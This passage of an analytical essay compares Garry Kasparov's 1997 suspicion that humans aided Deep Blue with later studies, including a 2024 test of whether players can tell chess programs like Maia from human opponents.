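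Kasparov's impression may have been more reliable than those amateurs' judgments, because he was a far stronger player and had about three minutes a move, while they had five minutes a game. But he had also faced few machines as strong as Deep Blue, and the correlations in the 2024 test provide no evidence that stronger players are better at recognizing a program whose style they do not expect. If anything, Maia fooled the stronger players more.

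Kasparov also erred in the same direction as the amateurs, taking a machine's play for a person's, but his reasons only partly matched theirs. They took programs for people mainly because the programs made mistakes, while he suspected a person because 37.Be4 was so good. He used their cue only when he called the missed draw "very human".

The 2024 test also set a different task, because one opponent played the whole game and the players did not know beforehand whether it was a human or a machine. Kasparov knew he was playing a machine and suspected that a person had stepped in at certain moments. Such help is probably harder to spot, because the machine would still play most of the moves and only one or two could reveal it.

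In a thought experiment, Eisma and colleagues argue that a world champion would find it very unlikely that an opponent who outplayed him was human, because no human is stronger than he is. This should have given Kasparov some reason in 1997 to doubt that a human was helping Deep Blue, since every grandmaster on IBM's team was weaker than he was. But a weaker player could still have helped by stopping the machine from making a single bad move.

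The AlphaZero study applies least to Kasparov's case in its subject matter, because AlphaZero developed its own ideas, whereas much of Deep Blue's chess knowledge came from people. Kasparov could have understood game two without learning new chess, but he lacked the continuations Deep Blue predicted after its own moves. These were in its log of the game, which he did not have until the match was over. The four grandmasters in the study had material of this kind to study between their two rounds of puzzles.
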